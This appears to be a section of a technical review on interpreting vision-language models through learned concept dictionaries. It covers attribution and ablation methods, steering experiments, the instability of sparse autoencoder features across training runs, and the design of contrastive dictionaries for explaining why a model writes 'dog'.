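At layer 31, only the rescaling and the unembedding are left. The rescaling divides the vector by a measure of its size. This measure is fixed for a given image, so dividing by it changes every contribution by the same factor and keeps their order. The other parts of the rescaling are also fixed, and we can include them in w. The contributions then add up to the logit, apart from a constant for each token.

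The contributions are less exact as predictions of what would happen without a concept, because removing a concept also changes the vector's length. Suppose the model divides z by its length, which is 2.44 in the example. The logit of "dog" is then 1.11, and "ball" contributes 0.57. Removing "ball" lowers the logit by 0.51, which is close to its contribution. But "long hair" contributes 0.07, and removing it raises the logit by 0.83, because it makes up so much of the vector that the other contributions grow considerably without it.

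Comparing two tokens helps here too, because the rescaling affects both. Removing "long hair" reduces the lead "dog" has over "cat" from 0.45 to 0.22, so the concept supports "dog", which matches the contributions. The distortion is also smaller for a concept that makes up less of the vector.

For a representation from an earlier layer, there is no fixed w. The remaining layers process the vector in ways that depend on what else it contains, so a concept's effect can differ from one image to the next. A common estimate is

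contribution ≈ activation × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the logit changes when a concept's activation changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training, gives the gradients for all concepts.

This estimate is only local because it assumes that the logit keeps changing at the same rate until the activation reaches zero. Suppose the later layers add 3 to the logit for each unit of "long hair" up to an activation of 1, and nothing beyond that. At an activation of 1.62, the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is zero, but removing the concept would lower the logit by 3.

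Integrated gradients, a more careful method, averages the gradient along the path from zero to the actual activation. Here the average is 1.85, and multiplying it by the activation of 1.62 gives the correct answer of 3.

The most direct method is ablation, which means removing the concept from the vector, running the remaining layers and recording how the logit changes. Each concept needs a separate run, which is easy for 20 concepts but takes a lot of compute for 20,000.

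Researchers must also choose whether to ablate a concept by setting its activation to zero or by replacing the activation with its average over many images. If a concept has an activation of about 0.6 in nearly every "dog" image, setting it to zero tests how much the concept matters for writing "dog" at all. Replacing it with the average over those images would change almost nothing, because the concept is about as active in this photograph as in the others.

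### Deleting and inserting concepts

Fel and colleagues noticed that these estimates are the same methods that researchers use to make heat maps, applied to concepts instead of pixels. Concept-based methods had used only a few of them. Kim and colleagues' original method for classifiers uses the gradient alone, for example, and CRAFT varies the concepts at random and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output each one accounts for. Fel and colleagues derived seven more, and adapted three tests from research on heat maps to compare them:

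- **C-Deletion** sets concepts to zero one at a time, starting with the most important, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly.
- **C-Insertion** starts with every concept at zero and adds them back. A good ranking makes the output rise quickly.
- **C-μFidelity** removes random sets of concepts and checks whether the output changes more when the removed concepts have higher importance scores.

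The tests use the rebuilt vector, so they ignore the residual. In the example, the rebuilt vector has a logit of 1.562. Deleting the most active concept first lowers the logit to 1.4 and then to 0, while deleting the concept with the largest contribution first lowers it to 0.162 and then to 0. The second ranking does better because it puts first the concept that accounts for most of the logit.

Fel and colleagues proved that this holds generally in a classifier's penultimate layer, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the internal values. There, ranking concepts by contribution gives the best possible order for both deletion and insertion. Activation times gradient, integrated gradients, ablation of single concepts and a method based on random masking all produce this order, and all four are also optimal for C-μFidelity. The gradient alone can give a different order. In the example,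 it would rank "brown" above "long hair", although "brown" is not active.

In experiments on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, importance estimates were generally less accurate in earlier parts of the network, as expected if the estimates are exact only when the rest of the calculation is linear. Layer 31 of a vision-language model is similar to a classifier's penultimate layer, apart from the rescaling, so ranking by contribution should work well there, but Fel and colleagues did not test captioning models.

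Their work also shows how importance scores for single images can help explain mistakes. A classifier labelled an orange as a lemon, and the most important concept was the texture of the peel, which the two fruits share. It also labelled a cathedral roof as a lemon because of a concept for the shape of lemon wedges. Across the lemon class, peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of images. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. Ranking the "dog" concepts by contribution might reveal similar patterns in images where the model wrote "dog" by mistake.

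### What observation can't tell us about intervention

Researchers often look for important concepts by checking which activations accompany a behaviour, and then change those concepts to control the behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied whether concepts found this way are good ones to change, using text-only language models.

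Their main argument is mathematical, but a small example illustrates it. Suppose every input in a study produces a vector whose third coordinate is 1. The researchers can't learn what would happen if that coordinate were 2, however many vectors and outputs they record. A model that ignores the coordinate and one that depends on it heavily could produce identical records.

Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an intervention moves the vector in a direction in which the observed vectors don't vary, the records are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless further assumptions about the model rule this out. This problem affects every statistic based on such records, including correlations and differences between averages. However, researchers with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient, which measures the local effect directly.

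The problem could affect the "dog" dictionary. A component identical in all 3,693 vectors could be the main reason the model writes "dog", and no comparison among those vectors would reveal it.

A direction that varies can also predict the output without affecting it. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, two coordinates always have the same value, and the output equals the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't change the output.

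#### Experiments on text models

Guo and colleagues then ran experiments on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used existing sparse autoencoders and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic.

In one case, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical measure had ranked 39 concepts by how strongly their activations were related to the model's answers on this task. Removing the top concept barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd changed the vectors only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 40.3%, so that concept had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Gradient estimates were close to the measured effects for both concepts. Guo and colleagues chose this case after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common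 it is.

Overall, when removing a concept had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would go up or down in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. Linear probes, which are regressions that predict the output from how strongly a concept is present, were right in only 17% to 35% of cases. They did worse than guessing, which would get about half right, because they used only the last position in the text. They therefore predicted no change for concepts that were active only at earlier positions, and those predictions counted as wrong.

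The probes also greatly overestimated the size of effects. For the concepts that the statistical measure selected, the gradient typically gave an effect 3% to 5% as large as the probe implied. When Guo and colleagues changed the vectors slightly, the actual effects closely matched the gradient.

Gradients become less reliable for larger changes. They predicted the right sign of the effect for nearly all concepts when the change was as large as the concept's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate.

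The method also affected which concepts looked best for steering. In 28 comparisons, the gradient identified the concept with the largest actual effect 16 times, the statistical measure three times, and the probe once.

None of these experiments ranked concepts by their activations on a single input, as the "dog" list does, so applying the results to such a ranking, or to models that process images, is an inference. The inference is reasonable because computing an activation doesn't involve the output. If statistics that use both activations and outputs can't establish the effect of an intervention, activations alone can't either. Activations still carry some information, since a concept with an activation of zero at the last layer contributes nothing.

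### Moving answers from one concept to another

Khayatan and colleagues intervened directly in vision-language models. They learned concepts by grouping internal states with K-means, so each concept vector is the centre of a group. Adding the difference between two concept vectors to the model's state should shift its output from one concept towards the other.

They tested this kind of steering on LLaVA with VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images. For each of three pairs of answers, they computed the difference between the two answers' average states. They added this difference at the last layer for every question in the test, whatever the model would otherwise have answered. There were about 4,900 answers in total.

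| Intended change | Change in number of original answers | Change in number of target answers | Accuracy on this type of question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" to "no" | −828 | +828 | 90.8% → 69.0% |
| "1" to "3" | −215 | +144 | 58.5% → 54.5% |
| "White" to "black" | −98 | +441 | 71.1% → 58.4% |

Accuracy on the other question types changed by at most about two percentage points. The fall within each type is unsurprising because the steering also changed correct answers.

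The interventions clearly affect the output, but their effects don't always match their names. The model gave 441 more "black" answers and only 98 fewer "white" ones, so most of the new "black" answers probably replaced answers other than "white". The vector seems to make "black" more likely in general, instead of only turning white into black. Similarly, a vector that Khayatan and colleagues found by comparing concepts produced 162 more "red" answers, but also about 20 more for each of four other colours.

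They also steered at the last layer, where an added vector acts on the logits almost directly. The average state before "no" differs from the average state before "yes" partly in whatever makes the model write one word rather than the other, so adding the difference should produce more "no" answers almost by construction. This confirms that the direction affects the output as expected, but it is weak evidence of how the model arrived at its original answers.

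Another experiment is a better test of the concepts themselves. Khayatan and colleagues tried to replace gendered words in captions with neutral ones, for example changing "a man riding a dirt bike" to "a person riding a dirt bike". One version added the same average difference to every state, while the other moved each gendered concept towards the most similar neutral concept.

| Model | Gendered terms | Made neutral with one average difference | Made neutral with differences between concepts |
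| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 232 | 632 |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 237 | 315 |
| Qwen2-VL | 926 | 134 | 300 |

Separate concepts worked better than a single average for all three models, which suggests that the concepts capture useful distinctions that the average misses. The advantage ranged from about a third more changes for Idefics2 to nearly three times as many for LLaVA.

Khayatan and colleagues note that not every difference between two concepts is a meaningful direction for steering. They suggest that one way to find meaningful directions is to test the differences and keep those that affect the answers most. Examples selected this way show that some differences can change the output, but not how often a typical difference would.

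### Inserting and suppressing concepts

Zhao and colleagues selected their concepts at random, which avoids this problem. They tested ten higher-level concepts from the SAE++ dictionary for Qwen3-VL on 100 COCO images each. They inserted a concept by increasing the activations of all the lower-level concepts in its group and passing the rebuilt vectors back to the model. They suppressed it by decreasing the same activations. Other language models then judged whether the concept had appeared in the model's description or disappeared from it.

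These are the success rates according to one judge, Claude Opus 4.8:

| Intervention | Insertion | Suppression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Random concepts | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Best single lower-level concept | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Whole group | 72.6% | 35.7% |

The results don't depend much on the judge. Averaged over four judges, the whole group succeeded in 71.0% of insertions and 40.1% of suppressions, compared with 11.1% and 12.4% for random concepts. Any large change to a model's internal state might disrupt its description, but the lower rates for random concepts show that such disruption doesn't explain most of the effect.

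Zhao and colleagues also checked whether steering affected 20 unrelated concepts. It changed fewer than one in 200 judgements about whether these concepts were present. But the concepts were rare in the original descriptions, so the test could hardly have detected any tendency to remove them. Zhao and colleagues describe their steering tests as an incomplete measure of causal control.

Two details limit what the results imply for the "dog" explanations. The interventions took place before the language model, so they could affect the entire description and do not show which concepts in the final state cause a particular word. The changes were also large, at three times the average activation in the ten training images where the group was strongest. Ordinary photographs would rarely, if ever, activate a concept that much.

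### Why a successful insertion isn't enough

Insertion shows that a direction can produce an effect, but not that it produced the original output. In the three-concept example, "brown" has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the logit of 2.7. Yet adding three units of "brown" would raise the logit to 4.2, so "brown" would pass an insertion test as a concept that makes the model write "dog".

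Suppression comes closer to answering the question, because it tests whether the output depends on something already present. But subtracting three times a high reference activation does far more than remove the concept. On most images, it would probably leave a strongly negative amount of the concept, a state that may never otherwise occur in the model.

A better test for the "dog" list would be to subtract each concept at its actual activation and measure how much the lead of "dog" over other tokens shrinks. Comparing the three most active concepts with other active concepts from the same dictionary would then show whether high activation is a good sign of importance. Parekh and colleagues did not run this test.

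A test that removes only what the dictionary assigns to a concept can underestimate the concept's importance. For example, subtracting "ball" at its activation of 0.7 lowers the logit by 1.4 but leaves 0.5 units of the same direction in the residual. Removing the direction completely would lower the logit by 2.4.

Removing concepts one at a time can also miss causes that can substitute for each other. Suppose an earlier layer represents both the animal's shape and its coat, and either is enough for the later layers to produce "dog". Removing one leaves the prediction unchanged because the other is still there, so testing them separately would make both seem irrelevant. Only removing both together would show that the model relies on them.

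This may be one reason suppression failed more often than insertion in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. After an intervention removes "table", one of their concepts, from the model's internal state, chairs and plates in the picture could still lead the model to mention a table.

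## Would another dictionary explain the same image differently?

Another dictionary would often explain the same image differently, even if it matched the images about as well on average. Parekh and colleagues published side-by-side explanations of five test photographs (two for "dog", one for "cat" and two for "bus") from four dictionaries: semi-NMF, K-means, PCA and Simple, which uses the longest training representations as its concepts. The model and the layer stayed the same, so any difference between the explanations comes from the dictionary.

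The lists differ as the average scores would suggest. Semi-NMF gave three concepts that fit the photograph and describe different aspects of it. The lists from K-means and Simple were repetitive, and PCA's words were often only loosely related to the photograph.

These lists can differ and still be accurate about the same representation. A K-means list shows which groups of "dog" images the representation most resembles, while a semi-NMF list shows which parts add up to it. But a reader normally sees only one list and can't tell which of its entries would still appear if the method changed.

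### Why a factorisation need not be unique

Different lists are possible even without a change of method. The learning step looks for matrices U and V whose product is close to Z. For any invertible matrix R,

UV = (UR)(R⁻¹V)

so UR is a different dictionary that gives exactly the same reconstruction, with activations R⁻¹V. Semi-NMF permits only those choices of R that keep the activations non-negative, which rules out many alternatives but not all of them.

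In an invented two-dimensional example, the first dictionary has "long hair" at (1, 0) and "small" at (0, 1). The second has the vectors p = (0.8, 0.6) and q = (0.6, 0.8).

| Photograph | Representation | Long hair | Small | p | q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 |
| C | (1.4, 1.4) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three photographs perfectly. For photograph A, the first lists "long hair" followed by "small", while the second lists only p, which someone might name "fluffy puppy".

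The penalty on activations would lead the algorithm to choose the second dictionary, because the activations add up to 6 with it and 8.4 with the first. This choice doesn't depend on how the model's later layers use the concepts. If they used hair length and size separately, the first dictionary would be the better description, but the algorithm would still choose the second.

### What changes with the number of concepts

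In Parekh and colleagues' tests, the average CLIPScore stayed about the same as K varied from 10 to 50. This is reassuring about the quality of the concepts, but it doesn't show that a given photograph would get the same list of most active concepts at each K.

Semi-NMF and K-means have similar average CLIPScores for "dog" but produce very different lists, so comparing averages can miss large differences between methods.

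A larger dictionary can also split a concept into narrower ones, as earlier research on sparse autoencoders found. Suppose a dictionary of 20 concepts explains a photograph with "long hair", "small" and "black and white". In a dictionary of 50, "long hair" might become "long hair on the face" and "long, wavy coat". If both are strongly active, they take two of the three places and "black and white" drops off the list, although the representation hasn't changed. The average score might not fall, because the new concepts fit the picture too.

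### Two runs, two dictionaries

Most of the evidence on how far dictionaries depend on the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, comes from sparse autoencoders. To compare the results of two runs, researchers first have to pair up the concepts, because their order is arbitrary. A common matching score uses the best one-to-one pairing:

score = max over pairings π of (1/K) × Σ cos(u_k, u′_π(k))

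Here u_k is a concept vector from the first run, and u′_π(k) is the vector matched to it from the second. The score is 1 if both runs produced the same vectors.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained autoencoders on several image encoders four times each, changing only the seed. For TopK autoencoders with 2,000 concepts on the encoder DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched concepts from different runs was 0.54. As a first approximation, they take a score of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts return in a rerun and half are new. The average alone can't establish this, since it would also be 0.5 if every concept came back with a similarity of 0.5. In an example that bears directly on explanations, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another (similarity 0.58).

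In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared individual pairs of concepts from different training runs on language models. The similarities fell into two groups, close matches and concepts without a real counterpart, which supports the idea that some concepts recur across runs and others don't. They counted a concept as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two runs shared 42% of 32,768 concepts for the small model Pythia 160M, and only 30% of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the concepts in a typical run appeared in no other.

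Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the training loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves). Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap.

A clear meaning is weak evidence that another run would find the same concept. In one study, a concept responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Yet the concept matched to it in the other run had a similarity of about 0.1.

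### The dispute over archetypal dictionaries

Fel and colleagues proposed a constraint to make dictionaries more stable. In an archetypal autoencoder, every concept vector must be a weighted average of real data points, or in practice of 32,000 cluster centres that summarise them. A relaxed version lets each vector move a short distance from such an average. On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the matching score from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained almost as much variance as the ordinary TopK autoencoder (89.3% versus 89.5%).

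Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this stability comes from the starting point. In the public code, every archetypal run begins with the same cluster centres as its concept vectors, so any two runs have identical dictionaries before training. The ordinary autoencoders in the comparison start from different random vectors. The archetypal runs could therefore agree at the end simply because training didn't move their vectors far.

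They tested this on DINOv2 by giving an ordinary autoencoder the same fixed start. The distance in the table is 1 minus the matching score, so a lower distance means more similar dictionaries.

| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Distance between two runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Different in each run | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | Same in both runs | 0.243 |
| Ordinary | Same in both runs | 0.068 |

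The fixed start gave more stability alone than with the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal autoencoders on Pythia 160M from different random starts and compared the dictionaries using a similar distance, based on each vector's nearest neighbour. The dictionaries became more alike, with the distance falling from about 0.88 to 0.35, but ordinary autoencoders reached 0.17 with the same amount of training.

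This is strong evidence that the original comparison did not isolate the effect of the constraint. It's weaker evidence that the constraint never helps, because Brzozowski and Chung used one set of training settings, only pictures of rabbits, and one layer of one language model. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

A shared starting point is still useful in practice because it helps two laboratories get the same dictionary from the same model. But their agreement would be weak evidence that the data favour those concepts over others. Runs that start far apart and end up close together are better evidence. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung propose a different constraint, on how each concept's encoder and decoder vectors relate, and report that it makes independent runs more similar.

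### Is semi-NMF more stable?

Fel and colleagues also tested semi-NMF on DINOv2. Its matching score was 0.925, compared with 0.54 for TopK, but it explained less of the variance (67% compared with 90%). If the "dog" dictionaries behave similarly, they should be more stable than most autoencoders.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Beyond SAEs* that one possible reason is that an autoencoder's encoder computes activations in a single step, so the dictionary learns from imperfect activations. They replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input, which is also how semi-NMF finds activations. They also added a step that undoes the shrinkage from the penalty, and a second penalty that discourages similar concepts from being active together. Across four vision and language settings, agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for the concept vectors and 35.9% higher for the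 activations than the average for six kinds of autoencoder.

Choi and colleagues also found that, in artificial data with known concepts, methods whose runs agreed more tended to recover the true concepts better. The correlation was 0.90 for concept vectors and 0.99 for activations. So agreement between independent runs is some evidence that a method has recovered the true concepts, though a method can make the same mistake in every run.

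However, semi-NMF's score may make it look better than it is. Brzozowski and Chung point out that cosine similarity is misleading when all the vectors share a large common component. They compare such vectors to the stars in a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth, however far apart they are. The cluster centres for DINOv2 had an average similarity of 0.30 with each other, but this fell to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean of the data. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a preprocessing step that would remove this component, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

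The problem could be worse for "dog", because the representations behind that dictionary probably have a lot in common and Parekh and colleagues don't subtract their average. Two unrelated "dog" concepts might have a similarity of 0.7 only because both contain whatever makes the model write "dog". A high matching score would mean little unless we also knew how similar different concepts in the same dictionary are.

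### When the names change but the space doesn't

Two lists can also differ because the dictionaries divide the same part of the representation in different ways, as p and q do in the invented example. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds and measured how often each concept from one run reappeared in the others, counting a similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. On average, concepts reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

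As a group, the concepts that almost never returned still covered much the same set of directions, or subspace, in each run, so they were not random. An individual vector could disappear while combinations of other vectors described the same information.

Removing the stable concepts damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable concepts are active less often. The unstable concepts tended to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words. If the same is true of vision-language models, the concepts that stay in a photograph's list across runs are probably better to rely on, but nobody seems to have tested this for explanations of "dog".

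### Similar vectors can have different effects

Two concepts can point in the same direction and still be active on different images, or on different parts of one image. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) therefore removed a concept, separately removed its partner from another run, and compared the two changes in the image encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. The study used the encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five autoencoders in each of three settings.

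The pass rate was 12% for layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used autoencoders with random concept vectors, so the passes weren't due to chance. A close match in direction did not guarantee a pass. In the DINOv2 layer 6 setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7 failed.

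A cheaper test predicted nearly all of the results. It compares what the two concepts add to the representation:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the similarity of the two concepts' vectors, ρ is the similarity of the concepts' activations across the images, and r is the size of the second concept's activations relative to the first's. The pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. Suppose r is 1 and c is 0.95. If ρ is also 0.95, the error is about 0.20 and the pair passes. If ρ is 0.7, the error is 0.67 and the pair fails, even though c is the same. This test gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

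### Do different kinds of autoencoder agree?

The dictionary can also affect how much a prediction seems to depend on one concept. In the invented example, suppose the logit of "dog" equals the first coordinate of the representation. For photograph C, "long hair" then contributes the entire logit of 1.4. With the other dictionary, p contributes 0.8 and q contributes 0.6, so removing either one leaves a logit of at least 0.6.

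In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in text-only models, using concepts that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed each concept and measured its word's logit. They also read the word's rank among all tokens directly from the layer where they removed the concept, and checked whether the rank stayed within twice its previous value. GemmaScope and LlamaScope are public collections of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models and Meta's Llama models.

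| Model | Autoencoders | Layers where the logit fell significantly | Concepts whose word kept its approximate rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
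| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

Overall, in 178 of 208 layers, the logit fell significantly more than it did for comparable concepts. But with LlamaScope, the word almost always kept roughly the same rank, which suggests that other concepts carried much of the same information.

Cho and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the autoencoder family. The table supports this only in part, because the LlamaScope results come from different models than the rest. Comparisons within one model are more reliable. GemmaScope and BatchTopK have similar results on Gemma-2-2B but differ clearly on Gemma-3-1B, where GemmaScope's concepts seem much less important. Even on the same model, the dictionaries differ in more than one way, including their training. So a finding that the model does or doesn't depend on a concept may apply only to the dictionary used.

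### A check for a single photograph

For "dog" explanations, a practical test would be to refit the dictionary many times and see which concepts stay in the photograph's list. This is a proposal, since neither Parekh and colleagues nor anyone else appears to have done it for this method. It could work as follows:

1. Fit 20 dictionaries with K = 20, each from a different random start and a random 90% of the training photographs. Fit a few more with K = 10, 30 and 50.
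2. Compute the photograph's three most active concepts with each dictionary, using the same λ.
3. For each concept in the original list, look for a counterpart in each new dictionary. Use Li's error, computed over the same set of photographs, so that both the vectors and the activations have to match.
4. Compute the same error between different concepts within one dictionary. If those errors are also low, the test is too lenient, probably because the concepts share a large common component.
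5. Next to each concept in the published list, report how often its counterpart was among the top three.

Changing only the random seed in step 1 is not enough, because refits on the same photographs would all have the same starting point. The scikit-learn code behind the original dictionaries starts from a singular value decomposition of the data unless the user supplies both a starting dictionary and starting activations. Brzozowski and Chung found the same flaw in the archetypal comparison.

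The extra computation for the refits should be modest. Parekh and colleagues spend most of the time for each word loading the model and data and extracting the representations, and the refits can reuse those.

For the photograph of the long-haired dog, "long hair" might stay in 19 of 20 lists, "small" in 14 and "black and white" in 5. It would be worth checking why "black and white" dropped out before dismissing it as an accident of one run. It may have ranked fourth, or the new dictionaries may have split it into narrower concepts, which is especially likely when K is 50. If they split it, the narrower concepts together should contribute about as much to the representation as the original did.

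## What do the listed concepts reveal about the model's reasoning?

Suppose the model writes "dog" about a photograph and the list of concepts includes "long hair". A reader could take this to support three different claims:

| Claim | In the example | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The information is present | The vector that predicts "dog" contains information about long hair | A breakdown of that vector |
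| The model used it for this token | "Dog" would have been less likely without the long hair | The concept's effect on the logits |
| The model went through certain steps | The model detected the coat, worked out that it belonged to an animal, and then arrived at "dog" | Readings and interventions at several layers and positions |

The list is evidence only that the information is present. Including each concept's contribution would give some evidence of whether the model uses that information, but only in the last step of the calculation. Neither can show the order in which the model detected the concepts, because both describe one layer at one position. A model that recognised the dog by its outline and only later detected the coat could end up with the same vector, and therefore the same list, as a model that recognised the dog by its coat.

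A vision-language model can hold information internally without using it in its answer. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* cites research by Fu and colleagues in which models answered visual questions incorrectly even though the information they needed could still be read from their internal states.

The model can also use a concept that has disappeared by the last layers. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, studied questions like "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", where the model answers "Africa" without mentioning elephants. Their models also generate images, so they substituted an internal vector for the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing" and had the model draw the result. For the model Show-o2, the vector just before the answer produced a picture of the unmentioned object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24, but for none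 at layer 27, near the end of the network. The method still worked at layer 27, where it drew all 15 objects from sentences that named them.

If captioning models behave similarly, a list from layer 31 could leave out a concept that was essential a few layers earlier. But the questions contained no images, and in the other four models the position just before the answer revealed the object much less often or not at all.

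### The dictionary contains only correct dogs

The list depends on which photographs were used to build the dictionary, even if it is read only as a description of what is present. The model and at least one person used the word "dog" for every photograph, so the 20 concepts separate kinds of "dog" image and don't necessarily explain why the model chose "dog" over "cat".

To find out whether a concept is associated with "dog" in particular, we also need to know how often it is active when the model predicts another word. Suppose a concept for leads is active in 30% of the "dog" images. It is closely associated with the word if it is active in 1% of other images, but has no association with it if it is active in 30% of them. The "dog" dictionary would be the same in both cases.

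The list may not show the features that all "dog" images share under a recognisable name, even though they could be the main reason the model predicted the word. Semi-NMF can spread these features over many concept vectors, and even if they had their own vector, its five example images would be a fairly arbitrary selection of dogs.

The concepts don't cover hallucinated dogs. If the model writes "dog" about a photograph of an empty park with a lead on a bench, the method can still list concepts, perhaps "playing outdoors" and "small", but anything specific to the mistake would probably remain in the residual. A sensible-looking list is therefore no evidence that the photograph contains a dog.

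### What would a contrastive dictionary need?

A dictionary that could help explain "dog" rather than "cat" would need at least the following:

1. **Mistakes as well as correct answers.** The images should include dogs that the model calls cats, cats that it calls dogs, and pictures with neither animal where it writes one of the words anyway. These mistakes are rare, so researchers would probably have to look for confusing pictures.
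2. **The same preceding text.** The model could complete a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a". Otherwise the vectors might differ only because one caption had already mentioned a sofa.
3. **One dictionary for all the vectors.** Separate dictionaries for "dog" and "cat" would have to be matched up afterwards.
4. **Similar scenes.** If most of the dogs are outdoors and most of the cats are indoors, the concept that best separates the words could be grass.
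5. **A test of the effect.** Researchers would need to measure how much each concept contributes to the difference between the two logits, and then remove it from the vector.

Nobody seems to have published a dictionary like this for vision-language models. The closest example is a calculation in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, which starts from a difference between states:

Δz = h − μ

Here h is the model's state for one image, and μ is its average state for images of other concepts, all given the same question. Subtracting μ removes much of what the question and the task contribute. The method rebuilds Δz as a sum, with non-negative weights, of word directions from the Jacobian lens, which translates intermediate states into words.

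For a picture of the Canadian flag, the largest weights went to "Canada" (42.1), "Canadian" (40.7) and "maple" (22.6). The lens ranked "maple" only 116th for the original state, so the contrast made this detail of the flag much more prominent. But μ averages over many countries, so explaining why the model answered "Canada" and not "Peru", whose flag is also red and white, would require a comparison with Peru specifically.

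### How contrasts pick up surface cues

A contrast can also pick out a concept that merely accompanies the one researchers are looking for. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied this problem in text-only models. Earlier researchers had looked for "reasoning features" (concepts in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are also called features) by comparing activations on step-by-step reasoning with activations on other text. But reasoning texts also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's break down", so the comparison would also select a feature for those phrases.

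Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features with the largest differences in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, even though the inserted tokens did not turn the text into reasoning.

This range includes weak effects. In the paper's main results, which cover 14 of the combinations, 23% to 66% of the features show large effects. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response, which makes the percentages somewhat higher than they would be with a single method.

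Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature to more than half its usual maximum, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should bring the activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is demanding, and Gemini 3 Pro also made the final classification. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may still be spread over many features.

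The sparsity penalty may help explain why the listed concepts can reflect cue words rather than reasoning. Suppose reasoning adds two things of length 1 to the model's state. One is a cue that always points in the same direction, like the word "wait". The other is the content of the reasoning, spread evenly over 100 directions at right angles to each other, so each has an activation of 0.1. If the penalty subtracts 0.5 from every activation, the cue keeps 0.5 and the content disappears, so the dictionary has a strong feature for the cue and none for the reasoning.

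The same could happen in a comparison of "dog" and "cat" images. The features that make an animal look like a dog vary a lot from picture to picture, while grass looks much the same. To check for this, one could edit grass into photographs of cats and see whether the supposed "dog" concept becomes active.

### Similar concepts in the visual tokens

Even a well-designed contrast at layer 31 would not show where a concept came from. Parekh and colleagues' small experiment on visual tokens gives some indication, because a concept found in those tokens cannot have come from the caption.

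Parekh and colleagues found a visual position that decoded to "dog" in 1,752 of the 3,693 photographs, then learned 20 concepts from the layer-31 vectors at those positions. They published 12 of them and judged six similar to concepts from the text positions, in both their example images and their words.

The model may have copied the overlapping concepts from the visual positions to the position that predicts the word, or it may have computed similar concepts separately at both from earlier visual information. To find out which, researchers would have to change a concept at the visual positions and see whether it also changed at the predicting position.

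The comparison adds a second selection effect. It excludes more than half of the photographs because none of their visual positions decoded to "dog", and the remaining ones may show unusually clear or large dogs. It also doesn't include concepts for other words, such as "cat".

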